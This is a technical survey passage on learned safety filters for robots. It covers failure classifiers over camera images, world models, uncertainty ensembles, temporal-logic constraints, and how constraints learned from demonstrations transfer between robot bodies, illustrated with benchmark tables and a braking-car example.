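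On the goal task, removing the cap lowered the average cost from 34.2 to 29.0, but the standard deviation between training runs rose from 2.7 to 14.0. The cap seems to make the results more consistent without making them safer on average, but three runs are too few to be sure.

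## Where do learned classifiers over encoded observations fit?

A learned failure classifier labels the present situation as failed or not failed. It does not predict future failures, so on its own it would detect a spill only once the sweets are on the table. It supplies an input that both families of methods need. A safety value function needs a margin function, and when nobody can write one, a classifier can take its place. A temporal-logic formula needs a truth value for each basic condition, such as "the robot is at the door", and classifiers can provide those too.

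Most of the methods so far received these inputs directly, for example as the distance to an obstacle. A robot with a camera has to extract the distance, or a count of spilled sweets, from an image, and a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers.

### From camera images to a safety filter

Latent Safety Filters, the method that Nakamura and colleagues tested on the bag of Skittles, works in five steps:

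1. An encoder compresses each observation into a latent state z, which is a vector of numbers. It can also use earlier observations, so that z includes information such as speed that a single image doesn't show.
2. A world model predicts the next latent state from z and an action. It learns from recordings of observations and actions, by comparing its predictions with what came next.
3. A failure classifier gives each latent state a score ℓ(z), which should be negative if the state has failed.
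4. Reinforcement learning finds a safety value function V(z), with the world model as the environment and ℓ(z) as the margin.
5. A safety filter uses V to check each proposed action.

The classifier trains on observations that a person or a simulator has labelled safe or failed, and gives each one a score ℓ(z). Its hinge loss is the average of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) over the safe examples plus the average of max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) over the failed ones. With δ = 1, a safe image that scores 0.4 has a loss of 0.6, a failed image with the same score has a loss of 1.4, and a safe image that scores 1.5 has none. If δ were 0, a classifier that scored every image 0 would have no loss.

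In the fourth step, the learner puts ℓ(z) into the discounted safety Bellman equation from the previous section. It trains on imagined rollouts, which are sequences of latent states predicted by the world model, so this step doesn't require the robot to spill anything more. Each rollout starts from a recorded observation. In the car task described below, rollouts last only 25 steps because longer ones drift away from the recorded data.

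While the robot runs, the filter evaluates each proposed action by the value of the latent state that the world model predicts will result. On the real robot, this value had to exceed a buffer of 0.3.

### What the filter achieved

The first test was a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, a problem small enough to compute the true unsafe set. The world model was trained on 2,000 recordings of random driving. The learned value function separated safe from unsafe states with an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 is perfect. A value function given the car's true position and the true margin scored 0.987. From 250 starting states where a collision was avoidable, the image-based policy avoided it in 240 and the policy given the true state in 246. Working from images reduced performance only slightly, at least when the recordings covered almost everything the car could do.

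In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected the fallen blocks only at step 28. The value function was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

Nakamura and colleagues then ran the arm from 50 starting positions. For comparison, they used the same world model and classifier to train a risk critic, which estimates the probability of failure.

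| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent Safety Filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The risk critic was very sensitive to its threshold. The Latent Safety Filter did better at 0.4, the only buffer reported, but still let the arm topple a block in one run out of five.

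The real robot's task was to pick up an open bag of Skittles. To train a policy that would reliably cause spills, the researchers sealed the bag and demonstrated lifting it by the closed end. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single sweet. A second policy, trained on careful demonstrations, dropped one sweet in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it, so the filter did not interfere with it.

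The same filter worked when the bag had a different colour or stood on a black cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the bags similarly but that the world model could not predict how the new ones would move.

### Why safe demonstrations were not enough

The real-robot filter used 1,300 recordings. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked up the bag without a spill in 150, and spilled the sweets in the other 150. A person then labelled the images that showed a failure.

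Both the classifier and the world model depend on those 150 spills. Without failed examples, the classifier could give every image a high score and incur no penalty in training, and a world model that has never been given a recording of falling sweets has little basis for predicting them. Nakamura and colleagues list this as a limitation. The method doesn't need demonstrations of recovery, because the value function uses imagined rollouts to find actions that rescue a tilting bag.

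### Flat scores and abrupt interventions

The hinge loss does not penalize the classifier for scoring a nearly failed state as high as a perfectly safe one, because neither state adds to the loss once both scores are above δ. The scores therefore tend to be flat on each side of the boundary, with a jump in between.

Suppose a classifier gives the braking car from the first section a margin of 1 whenever d is at least 0, and −1 otherwise. Without a discount, the safety value is then 1 at every state from which the car can stop and −1 at every other state. The unsafe set is still correct, but the value no longer shows how close the car is to it. If the car keeps its speed at (6, 3), it moves to (3, 3), where it can stay safe only by braking fully. With distance as the margin, the value drops from 3 to 0, and a barrier condition with α = 0.5 forbids the move. With the classifier, the value stays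 at 1, so the condition allows the move for any α. The filter therefore doesn't intervene until the last moment, when it has to brake hard.

One advantage of the classifier's flat scores is that, with a discount of γ = 0.9, they give the doomed state (9, 5) a value with the correct sign. The value is −0.31, compared with +0.86 under the distance margin.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, study this problem and prove a bound on how fast the value can change from one state to a neighbouring one. Let L_ℓ be the steepest slope of the margin, L_V the steepest slope of the value, and L_f the most by which one step of the dynamics can stretch the distance between two states. If γL_f is below 1, then

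L_V ≤ L_ℓ × max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}.

When the dynamics do not stretch distances, the value is never steeper than the margin. The theorem therefore shows that a smooth margin is enough for a smooth value. A steep margin can produce a steep value, as in the car example, but the theorem does not show that it always does. The condition is also demanding, because with γ = 0.99 the dynamics may stretch distances by only about 1% per step.

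Their remedy, LatentCBF, trains a smoother margin from the same safe and failed labels. It picks a safe latent state and a failed one, takes a random point on the line between them, and penalises the classifier if its slope there differs from a chosen target. Other loss terms keep the safe scores above zero and the failed ones below. In a simulated driving task, this reduced the largest jump in the margin between two steps from 1.2 to 0.17 without making the classifier less accurate.

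The new filter looks for the action closest to the proposed one that meets the barrier condition, instead of switching completely to the safest action. With the smoother margin, its average correction was 1.1, which is 45% smaller than the 2.0 from switching. With the old margin, its average was 1.3, which is 13% smaller than the 1.5 from switching. The percentages make the difference between the margins look larger than it was because switching required bigger corrections with the smoother margin.

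LatentCBF also changes the data used to train the value function by taking half of the imagined rollouts from the task policy. A value function trained only on the safest actions gives poor estimates for the actions a task policy proposes, which are the ones a filter has to evaluate. Without the task-policy rollouts, the real arm moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials.

The filters helped most clearly when used with a complete policy on the Skittles task. Each variant had 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

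| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to the safest action | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, old margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill. The first two stopped the robot when it would otherwise have spilled, while LatentCBF often guided it to a safer grasp. The percentages depend on the starting positions, which the researchers chose to produce unsafe, safe and mixed behaviour.

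### Predictions outside the training data

A world model can be badly wrong about situations that its recordings do not cover. In the car task, Nakamura and colleagues tested a world model trained without any recordings of right turns. The filter then marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could have avoided the obstacle. This error made the filter too cautious, but other errors are dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a car with two areas to avoid, one of which it never enters in the recordings. When the world model simulates the car driving into that area, the simulated car suddenly jumps to a safe place. A value function that learns from these simulations will treat the area as harmless.

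Their method, UNISafe, detects these cases with an ensemble, a group of networks that each predict the next latent state and how uncertain it is. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the situation is random but familiar. If each predicts a narrow range and the ranges differ, the networks lack data. UNISafe measures the second kind of uncertainty, u, and replaces the margin with

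min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where ε is a threshold and κ a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u exceeds ε. The value function then steers away from unfamiliar situations in the same way as from known failures, several steps ahead.

Seo and colleagues set ε with conformal prediction, a way of choosing thresholds from held-out data. They measure u on recordings that the networks did not train on, and choose ε so that u exceeds it too often in only a small share of those recordings. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not guarantee that the filter will detect an unfamiliar one.

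In one test, UNISafe trained on 1,000 drives in which a simulated car never left the corridor it had to stay within. The value function it learned classified 93% of the safe states and 95% of the unsafe ones correctly. This is close to learning safety from safe demonstrations alone, but the recordings must cover most of the safe region, because the method treats any region they don't cover as unsafe. The result also depends on the threshold ε. Raising it by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states recognised from 95% to 43%.

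In the next, harder test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top block stayed on the bottom one. Each filter ran from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent Safety Filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Uncertainty only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
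| UNISafe, trained on successes and failures | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Here safe recordings with an uncertainty measure did about as well as labelled failures without one. Combining the two did better than either, although the filter then overrode the arm in more than a third of steps. A variant that did not separate randomness from lack of data had slightly fewer failures (18%) but left 28% of runs unfinished.

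### When every prediction is wrong in the same way

Ensemble members that learn from the same data can share the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrate this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that enters a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The images look normal, and every network predicts the usual speed. Their disagreement stays low until the car hits the obstacle, so UNISafe does not react.

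Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's recent errors by comparing, at each step, the latent state it predicted with the one the encoder computes from the new image. These errors determine a radius around the next prediction. The filter searches within that radius for the latent state with the lowest value, and judges the action by that value. For the braking car, suppose recent predictions of the distance were off by up to 2. A predicted state of (4, 3) has a value of 1, but the true state could be (2, 3), where the value is −1, so the filter brakes.

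The radius adapts as the robot moves. In the experiments, the target was a radius that would contain 80% of the errors. Each error beyond the radius lowered the tolerated miss rate by 0.04, which widened the radius, and each error within it raised the rate by 0.01, so four errors within the radius offset one beyond it. A fixed cap on the radius keeps the search close to the prediction, since distant latent states may not correspond to anything physical.

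Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings with each filter under three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. All the filters prevented many failures under normal conditions. When the images reached the world model ten steps late, or about two-thirds of a second, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato, UNISafe also did well, because the networks' predictions did differ for such an unusual action.

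This approach can react only after the first bad predictions. Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but the bound is loose. With the settings of their simulated arm task, it allows the error to exceed the radius on up to 47% of the steps in a 100-step episode. The bound also applies to prediction errors, not failures, and a single error at the wrong moment could cause a failure.

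### The choice of encoder

Training an encoder from scratch takes many images, so robotics researchers often start with one already trained on a large image collection. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these encoders in simulation. In one task, a humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. The next table shows three encoders that stayed frozen, meaning that training the filter did not change them. DINO learned from a large collection of unlabelled images, and R3M from first-person videos. The second column gives the correlation between the failure classifier's score and the true label. The last two columns give the average number of violating steps per episode, first when the filter scored the proposed action directly and then when it scored the world model's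 prediction of the next state.

| Encoder | Classifier correlation | Violations, direct | Violations, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, all image patches | 0.77 | 3.52 | 1.86 |
| DINO, one summary vector | 0.45 | 1.28 | 3.64 |
| R3M | 0.51 | 1.88 | 8.14 |

The robot averaged 4.98 violating steps without a filter, and more than that with the filter that combined R3M with a world model. Tabbara and colleagues found that this world model predicted images poorly. Among the three encoders, the one with the best classifier also had the worst filter when the filter scored actions directly. A classifier can be accurate about the present even when its latent states are hard to use for judging the future, so testing the classifier alone is a poor way to evaluate the filter.

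Fine-tuning, or letting the encoder change while the value function trains, reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons. With the DINO summary vector, they fell from 1.28 to 0.42. But fine-tuning changes the latent states, so the old world model no longer fits them. It can also make the robot too cautious. In a task where a car had to reach a goal, fine-tuning the same encoder reduced violations from 48.6 to 30.7 but also lowered the success rate from 44% to 26%.

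A poor result with images can have causes other than the classifier. Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, trained filters for a walking robot without a failure classifier. The margin during training was the measured distance to the nearest obstacle minus one metre. The filters received camera images, laser scanner (LiDAR) readings, or both. The table gives the share of runs with a collision.

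| Input to the filter | Simulation | Real robot | Real robot after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 30% | 80% | 50% |
| LiDAR | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Both | 18% | 20% | 10% |

Even with an exact margin, the camera-only filter transferred badly to the real robot. Fine-tuning on 157 recordings of a person steering the robot helped, but half of the runs still ended in a collision. Adding a world model changed the results little. Each filter had only ten real tests, which were harder than the simulated ones because the obstacle always stood in the robot's way. Despite these limitations, the gap between camera and LiDAR is large enough to suggest that a robot that can measure distance directly should do so.

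### Classifiers as the conditions of a formula

A formula over images needs a classifier for each of its basic conditions. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) uses a grid world in which a robot must visit a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before it reaches a door, and must never enter lava. As a formula, this is "no door until pickaxe, and no door until gem, and eventually door, and always no lava". The robot receives only a picture of the grid, so a classifier has to label each picture as pickaxe, gem, door, lava or empty before anyone can check the formula.

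A failure classifier could not replace these labels, because an image of the robot at the door does not show whether it has already visited the gem. The formula keeps track of past events, which the classifiers detect from individual observations.

#### What one wrong label does

The next table shows four runs of five steps. In the last three, the classifier makes one mistake.

| What happened | Labels from the classifier | True verdict | Computed verdict |
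|---|---|---|---|
| pickaxe, empty, gem, empty, door | the same | satisfied | satisfied |
| pickaxe, empty, gem, empty, door | pickaxe, empty, empty, empty, door | satisfied | violated |
| pickaxe, empty, gem, empty, door | pickaxe, lava, gem, empty, door | satisfied | violated |
| pickaxe, lava, gem, empty, door | pickaxe, empty, gem, empty, door | violated | satisfied |

The second run fails because the robot seems to reach the door without the gem. If it had visited the gem twice, missing one visit would have made no difference. But nothing later in the run can undo a false lava label, because "always" requires every step to be clear. The last row is dangerous because a single missed hazard makes an unsafe run look compliant.

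Such errors add up over long runs. Suppose the classifier wrongly reports lava in 1% of safe pictures, independently of each other. The chance that a safe run of 100 steps gets through without a false alarm is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of such runs will be wrongly judged unsafe. With "eventually", false reports can make a run wrongly pass. If the classifier wrongly reports a gem at the same rate, about 63% of 100-step runs that never reach the gem will seem to include a visit to it.

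A signal temporal logic formula can use the classifier's score directly as the robustness of a basic condition, so an uncertain label gives a robustness near zero instead of a definite true or false. But the scores have no natural unit. A score of 0.3 from a spill classifier is not comparable to a distance of 0.3 metres, yet joining the two conditions with "and" takes the smaller number. The flat scores described above are also a problem here, because they give every satisfied condition about the same robustness.

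#### Learning the conditions from verdicts on whole runs

Labelling every picture for every condition is a lot of work. DeepDFA needs only the formula and a verdict on each whole run. It first translates the formula into an automaton, with states such as "has the pickaxe only" and "has both". Instead of following one arrow at a time, it keeps a probability for each automaton state and updates them with

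q_t = p₁(q_{t−1}T₁) + p₂(q_{t−1}T₂) + … + p_n(q_{t−1}T_n).

Here q_t lists the probabilities of the automaton states after step t, p_j is the classifier's probability that the picture shows symbol j, and the matrix T_j describes where symbol j leads from each state.

Suppose the robot has the pickaxe and the classifier gives an 80% probability that the next picture shows the gem and a 20% probability that the cell is empty. The automaton is then in "has both" with probability 0.8 and in "has the pickaxe only" with probability 0.2. If the robot next reaches the door, the formula holds with probability 0.8. If the run is labelled "satisfied", the training loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. Training reduces this loss by raising the probability of "gem" for that picture, so the classifier learns to recognise gems without any picture being labelled as one.

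Umili and colleagues report that this worked better than standard networks for sequences, such as recurrent networks and transformers, which do not receive the formula. But a classifier can learn from the verdicts only the distinctions that matter to the formula. The pickaxe and the gem play the same role in this rule, so a classifier that swaps them gets every verdict right. The mistake would appear only under a new rule, such as one that requires the pickaxe first. DeepDFA also assumes that exactly one symbol holds at each step. If ten conditions can hold in any combination, it may need up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 symbols.

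#### Learning from rewards

Neural reward machines use the same idea in reinforcement learning. The automaton predicts a reward at each step, and the classifier trains on the difference between the predicted and actual rewards, so it gets feedback throughout the run instead of only at the end. The policy receives the picture along with the automaton's probabilities, which indicate what the robot has already visited.

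The original version needs the automaton in advance. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) removes this requirement by learning the automaton and the classifier together from rewards. The user chooses only how many symbols and automaton states to allow. In navigation tasks with either positions or images as input, the agent generally earned more reward than one with a recurrent network. Allowing 30 automaton states instead of 5 made little difference. However, the experiments set the number of symbols to the correct value, five, which a user would not normally know. The learned symbols also have no names, so a person must work out which one means lava before reading the rule.

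The advantage was largest in tasks with an "always avoid" rule. Dewidar and Umili attribute this to the immediate negative reward after each violation. The agent therefore learned to recognise the forbidden items by entering them, which a safe demonstrator never does.

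## Do demonstrations reveal the rule itself, and does it transfer?

Safe demonstrations mostly reveal the unsafe set, the states from which breaking the rule is unavoidable. This set depends on both the rule and the demonstrator's physical limits. The rule "never hit the wall" is the same for every car, but the states from which a crash is unavoidable depend on the car's brakes. A constraint learned from one car can therefore be wrong for another, even if it fits the demonstrations perfectly.

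### Why the learner finds the unsafe set

The proof by Qadri and colleagues starts with the lemma that an agent that must avoid the failure set has the same best policies as one that must avoid the unsafe set, because entering the unsafe set always leads to failure later. This assumes that each run lasts long enough for the failure to happen. If a recording of the braking car ends at (2, 3), it contains no crash, so a learner would count that state as safe.

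The rest of the proof concerns the game between a constraint and a policy. In the first round the constraint forbids nothing, so the learner's policy simply pursues reward. Qadri and colleagues assume that training keeps some randomness in this policy, so it visits every state with some probability. A classifier then learns to tell the learner's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives a state s the score

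c(s) = ln(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)),

where ρ is how often each of them visits s. If a state accounts for 2% of the learner's steps and 0.5% of the expert's, its score is ln 4, or about 1.4. If the expert never visits it, the score is infinite.

By the lemma, the expert never visits the unsafe set, so every unsafe state has an infinite score. Qadri and colleagues also assume that the expert visits every other state at least occasionally, which makes all the other scores finite. The states with infinite scores are then exactly the unsafe set.

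### When the expert leaves safe states unvisited

The assumption about the expert's visits is strong. Without it, the classifier gives an infinite score to every state the learner visits and the expert does not, whether or not the state is dangerous. If the recorded driver never exceeds speed 3, a car at speed 4 with the wall 100 units away gets the same score as a car at (2, 3). The result is the trivial solution from the first section, which allows only what the expert did.

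In the proof, the expert covers all the safe states because it chooses trajectories at random, favoring better ones. Under Scobee and Sastry's version of this model, a trajectory whose reward is 10 lower than another's is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times less likely, so a few hundred recordings probably won't contain it. The theorem therefore assumes unlimited data from a somewhat random expert, while real learners depend on varied tasks and smooth functions to make up for states missing from the recordings.

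Yue and colleagues describe which cost functions are consistent with an expert's behavior when the learner knows the reward. Any action that would have earned more reward than the expert's choice must lead to a higher total cost. If an action would have earned no more, these functions don't make it costlier than the expert's choice. The learned cost therefore doesn't penalize such actions, even if the true rule forbids them. This does no harm until the agent gets a new task that rewards one of them.

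### An agile and a sluggish car

Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated car that had to reach various goals without hitting a round obstacle with a radius of 1. The car's state is its position and heading. It moves forward at a speed of 0.6 unless the driver intervenes. The driver can change this speed by up to 1.5 in the agile version and 0.7 in the sluggish version, and the same limits apply to the turning rate. A disturbance can push the car by up to 0.6 in each of two directions, or about 0.85 diagonally.

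The two cars have different unsafe sets because they can back away from the obstacle at different speeds. When the agile car faces the obstacle, it can back away at a speed of 0.9, which is faster than any push. The sluggish car can back away at only 0.1, so near the obstacle it cannot escape a steady push.

The demonstrators were policies trained with full knowledge of the obstacle. The researchers collected about 150 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and used Kim and colleagues' multi-task method to learn a constraint for each car. For comparison, they computed the true unsafe sets numerically on a grid with 200 points for each of the three variables. The learned constraint was larger for the sluggish car than for the agile one, and both resembled the computed unsafe sets. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to places that the demonstrations hardly covered.

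The resemblance is mainly visual. The paper also presents classification scores as support for the theorem, but according to the caption, they compare the learned set with the true *failure* set. Agreement with the failure set would not be evidence that the learner had found the unsafe set. For the sluggish car, where the two sets differ most, it would count against the theorem. The caption may be a mistake, but as printed, the scores do not test the claim.

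The experiment also suggests that the difference is easy to miss with agile robots. An agile robot can avoid failure from almost anywhere outside the failure set, so its unsafe set is hardly larger than the failure set. Qadri and colleagues point out that earlier work on inverse constraint learning often used agile systems, which made the learned constraint seem to be the failure set.

### Moving a constraint to another body

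Suppose we learn a constraint from the braking car, whose brakes cut its speed by 1 per step, and apply it to a car whose brakes cut speed by 3 per step. The table shows the distance each car needs to stop.

| Speed | Brakes cut speed by 1 | Brakes cut speed by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 6 | 15 | 3 |

At (2, 3), the car with strong brakes can stop at once, two units from the wall. The learned constraint still forbids this state, because no driver with weak brakes ever passed through it. At speed 6, the constraint keeps the strong-braked car 15 units from the wall when 3 would be enough.

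Transfer in the opposite direction is dangerous. A constraint learned from the car with strong brakes allows (2, 3), where the car with weak brakes can no longer avoid a crash. A safety filter that checks only whether the current state is allowed will intervene too late.

But we can repair this second error by treating the learned constraint as the failure set and computing a new unsafe set from it with the weak-braked car's dynamics. Even under full braking, that car goes from (2, 3) into the wall, which the learned constraint forbids, so the new set includes (2, 3). If the weak-braked car can stop in time, it never enters a forbidden state while braking, because the strong-braked car could stop from all the same states. The new set is therefore exactly the right unsafe set for the weak-braked car.

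This repair does not work in the other direction, because the constraint from the weak-braked car already contains (2, 3) and a new computation can only add states. The most useful demonstrator is therefore the one with the most control over its movements. Its constraint is closest to the failure set, and the limits of other agents can be added to it.

Whether a learned constraint transfers also depends on its form. The first section's two-route example showed how a penalty can fail when the rewards change. Yue and colleagues prove that a change in the dynamics can cancel out a penalty in the same way, for instance when a slower robot takes longer over the safe route. A learned cost, used as a constraint, preserves safety in the critical regions that the old and new environments share. However, learning a cost takes more data than learning a penalty. Yue and colleagues' upper bound on the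 number of samples is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for a discount of γ = 0.99, though the actual difference may be much smaller.

#### Errors about the demonstrator's own body

A learner can also misjudge what the demonstrator was able to do. Zhang and colleagues fit a model of the dynamics to the demonstrations and analyse how errors in this model affect the recovered constraint when its general form is known.

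The driver from the first section shows how this can happen. Starting at (6, 3), the driver kept the speed once, braked three times and stopped at the wall. Suppose the learner wrongly believes that the brakes cut the speed by 3. It will then conclude that the driver could have kept the speed once more, reached (0, 3) and stopped there sooner. Since the driver did not do this, the learner infers that (0, 3) is forbidden. But a car at (0, 3) has not hit anything. The driver avoided that state because the real brakes are too weak to stop the car from there, and the learner has made this limit part of the rule.

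### Recovering the failure set from several bodies

Qadri and colleagues propose, as future work, collecting demonstrations under various dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that all of the constraints forbid. This would keep the states in which harm has already happened, because those are forbidden under any dynamics. It would remove a state that is forbidden only because an agent with weak brakes couldn't stop before hitting a wall, as long as the demonstrations included an agent whose brakes were good enough.

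In the car example, the intersection is the constraint from the car with the strongest brakes, because if that car cannot avoid a crash from some state, neither can the others. If its brakes cut the speed by 3, the intersection still includes (0, 4), although a car there has not crashed. The intersection would reduce to "never let d fall below 0" only if one car could stop instantly from any speed. Several bodies help more when each has a different weakness, such as one that brakes badly and another that steers badly.

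Intersecting learned constraints also accumulates dangerous errors, because the intersection misses every failure state that any one of the constraints misses. If five constraints each independently miss 5% of the failure states, the intersection misses about 23%.

### Does a formula avoid the problem?

A formula such as "always d ≥ 0" applies to any car, whatever its brakes. But a formula can also encode the demonstrator's limits. Suppose the user supplies the template "whenever the speed is at least 3, the distance is at least a", and the learner looks for the tightest fit. The recorded driver's distances at speed 3 are 6 and 3, so the learner sets a to 3. This is the stopping distance of the weak brakes at that speed, and the rule is unnecessary for the strong-braked car.

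The choice of features makes the difference. If the learner receives only the distance, it cannot express a condition that depends on speed, so it cannot learn the stopping distance at each speed. The same would be true of a numeric cost with only that input. Qadri and colleagues note that claims that a learned reward will transfer usually assume features that do not depend on the dynamics. They suggest trying such features for constraints, provided the new body can match the expert's behaviour on them.

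Removing speed from the features has a drawback, because some rules depend on speed. A norm against tailgating, for example, requires a larger gap at higher speeds. Demonstrations from only one kind of car don't show whether the drivers kept their distance because of a norm or because of their brakes. Deadlines raise the same problem. If a fast robot always reaches its goal within nine steps, a formula fitted tightly to its demonstrations may include "within nine steps", which a slower robot cannot satisfy.

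There is little direct evidence on how well inferred formulas transfer between bodies. ILCL's transfer tests changed the maps, surfaces and hole angles, but not the body.

### Keeping the rule and relearning the value

If a formula describes the rule without the demonstrator's limits, the two families of methods could be combined by giving every agent the same formula and having each agent learn from it a safety value function for its own body.

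For "always d ≥ 0", the distance itself can serve as the margin. A rule that depends on the past needs an automaton to record the agent's progress. If we replace the wall in the car example with a stop line, the car must not cross the line until it has stopped. It may then speed up again and cross. The formula is "d ≥ 0 until v = 0", and the automaton works as follows.

| Progress so far | What happens next | New progress |
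|---|---|---|
| Not yet stopped | The car is moving and d ≥ 0 | Not yet stopped |
| Not yet stopped | The speed is 0 | Has stopped |
| Not yet stopped | The car is moving and d < 0 | Violated |
| Has stopped, or violated | Anything | No change |

The value function then takes a pair (s, q) as its input, where s is the car's state and q is its progress. With l_q as the margin that applies at stage q, the safety Bellman equation becomes

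V(s, q) = min{l_q(s), max over a of V(s′, q′)},

where s′ is the next state and q′ is the progress after it. Before the stop, the margin is the distance to the line. After the stop, there is nothing left to violate. With weak brakes, the state (2, 3) is therefore unsafe if the car has not yet stopped and safe if it has. With strong brakes, it is safe in both cases. Changing the brakes changes V but leaves the formula and the automaton alone.

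#### Automaton Constrained Q-Learning

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) turns this pairing into a training method. The user supplies the formula, and standard software translates it into an automaton. Some of the automaton's states are dead ends, meaning the agent can never satisfy the formula from there. For each of the other states, the method collects the conditions that lead into a dead end and uses their negation as the safety condition. The remaining transitions out of that state give the next goals.

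The agent learns one score for future reward and another for safety. The safety score estimates the lowest robustness of the current and later safety conditions. The agent learns it using the discounted equation described earlier, with a discount that rises toward 1. Among the actions with a safety score above 0, the agent takes the one with the highest reward score. To speed up learning, it also uses hindsight experience replay, which trains it on failed attempts as if the place it reached had been the goal.

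Manganaris and colleagues trained the method in simulation on the same five types of formula, using a point that moves in a plane, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. They compared it with two earlier methods: reward machines, which end an attempt at the first violation, and the Logical Options Framework, which subtracts a large penalty for each violation. The table shows the average success rate over five training runs for the three tasks with a safety condition.

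| Task and body | Automaton Constrained Q-Learning | Logical Options Framework | Reward machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal and always avoid a region: point | 100% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Same task: quadcopter | 95% | 15% | 2.5% |
| Same task: four-legged robot | 85% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Avoid a region until the first goal, then reach a second: point | 60% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Same task: quadcopter | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
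| Same task: four-legged robot | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Alternate between two goals and always avoid a region: point | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Same task: quadcopter | 82.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Same task: four-legged robot | 77.5% | 0% | 0% |

The method works with very different robot bodies, but not reliably with all of them. The point robot's 60% success rate has a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points, which is possible only if three training runs always succeeded and two always failed. The point is the simplest body, so the two runs are unlikely to have failed because the robot was hard to control.

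When Manganaris and colleagues replaced the lowest safety margin with the usual discounted sum of costs, average success on the tasks with safety conditions fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. They also trained a policy for a robot arm that had to visit three points in a cabinet without touching the walls or table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and they then ran it on a real arm in a cabinet with the same geometry.

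The agents learned by trial and error from a formula that the researchers wrote, not from demonstrations, and they could break the rule in simulation as often as necessary. Applying the method to a formula inferred from demonstrations would add any errors in the inference.

#### Tasks that an agent can put off forever

An agent that picks an action with the highest value at every step may never satisfy a temporal formula such as "eventually", a problem that does not arise with "always". Sharpless and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* with a system that has two states, 0 and 1, and can move to either at every step. For the formula "eventually 1", staying at 0 has the same value as moving to 1, because the system can still move to 1 at the next step. The agent may therefore stay at 0 forever.

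To fix this problem, So and colleagues aim for the best score in the shortest possible time, which requires a timer or some memory of the past. They prove that the resulting policies are optimal for a broad class of formulas.

A safety filter has the same problem. It allows any action after which the agent could still satisfy the formula, so it never interrupts a policy that keeps delaying the task. The filter guarantees the formula if every "until" and "eventually" has a deadline, as So and colleagues show. The deadline must suit the agent's body, as noted above.

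In a grid world, two agents had work to do and had to stay exactly two cells apart, but the policy being filtered made one of them go for coffee. A filter based on the whole formula led the agents to complete the work, while one based only on the safety conditions kept them safe but deadlocked. In a test with a small drone, too, only the filter based on the whole formula completed the task. The guarantee does not cover these tests because their formulas include goals without a deadline.

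### A barrier around one demonstration

Robustness can also produce a control barrier function without any reinforcement learning. Akella, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures*, start from a given formula and one trajectory that satisfies it. If the trajectory has robustness ρ, and robustness changes by at most L per unit of distance, then any trajectory that stays within ρ/L of it at all times satisfies the formula too. The barrier function is

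h(x, t) = ρ² − L²‖x − s(t)‖²,

where x is the agent's position at time t and s(t) is the demonstrator's. It is non-negative exactly inside a tube of radius ρ/L around the demonstration. The robot in the second section that stayed clear of blue until it reached green had a robustness of 0.03. With L = 1, another robot could deviate from its path by at most 0.03. A demonstration that only narrowly satisfies the rule is good for locating the rule's threshold, as in TeLEx, but bad for this purpose.

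The tube depends on the formula and the demonstration, not on the follower's body, so a follower may be unable to stay inside it. The proof by Akella and colleagues assumes that the controls can move the state in every direction and have no upper limit. The braking car meets neither assumption, because braking changes its distance only by changing its speed, and its braking force is limited.

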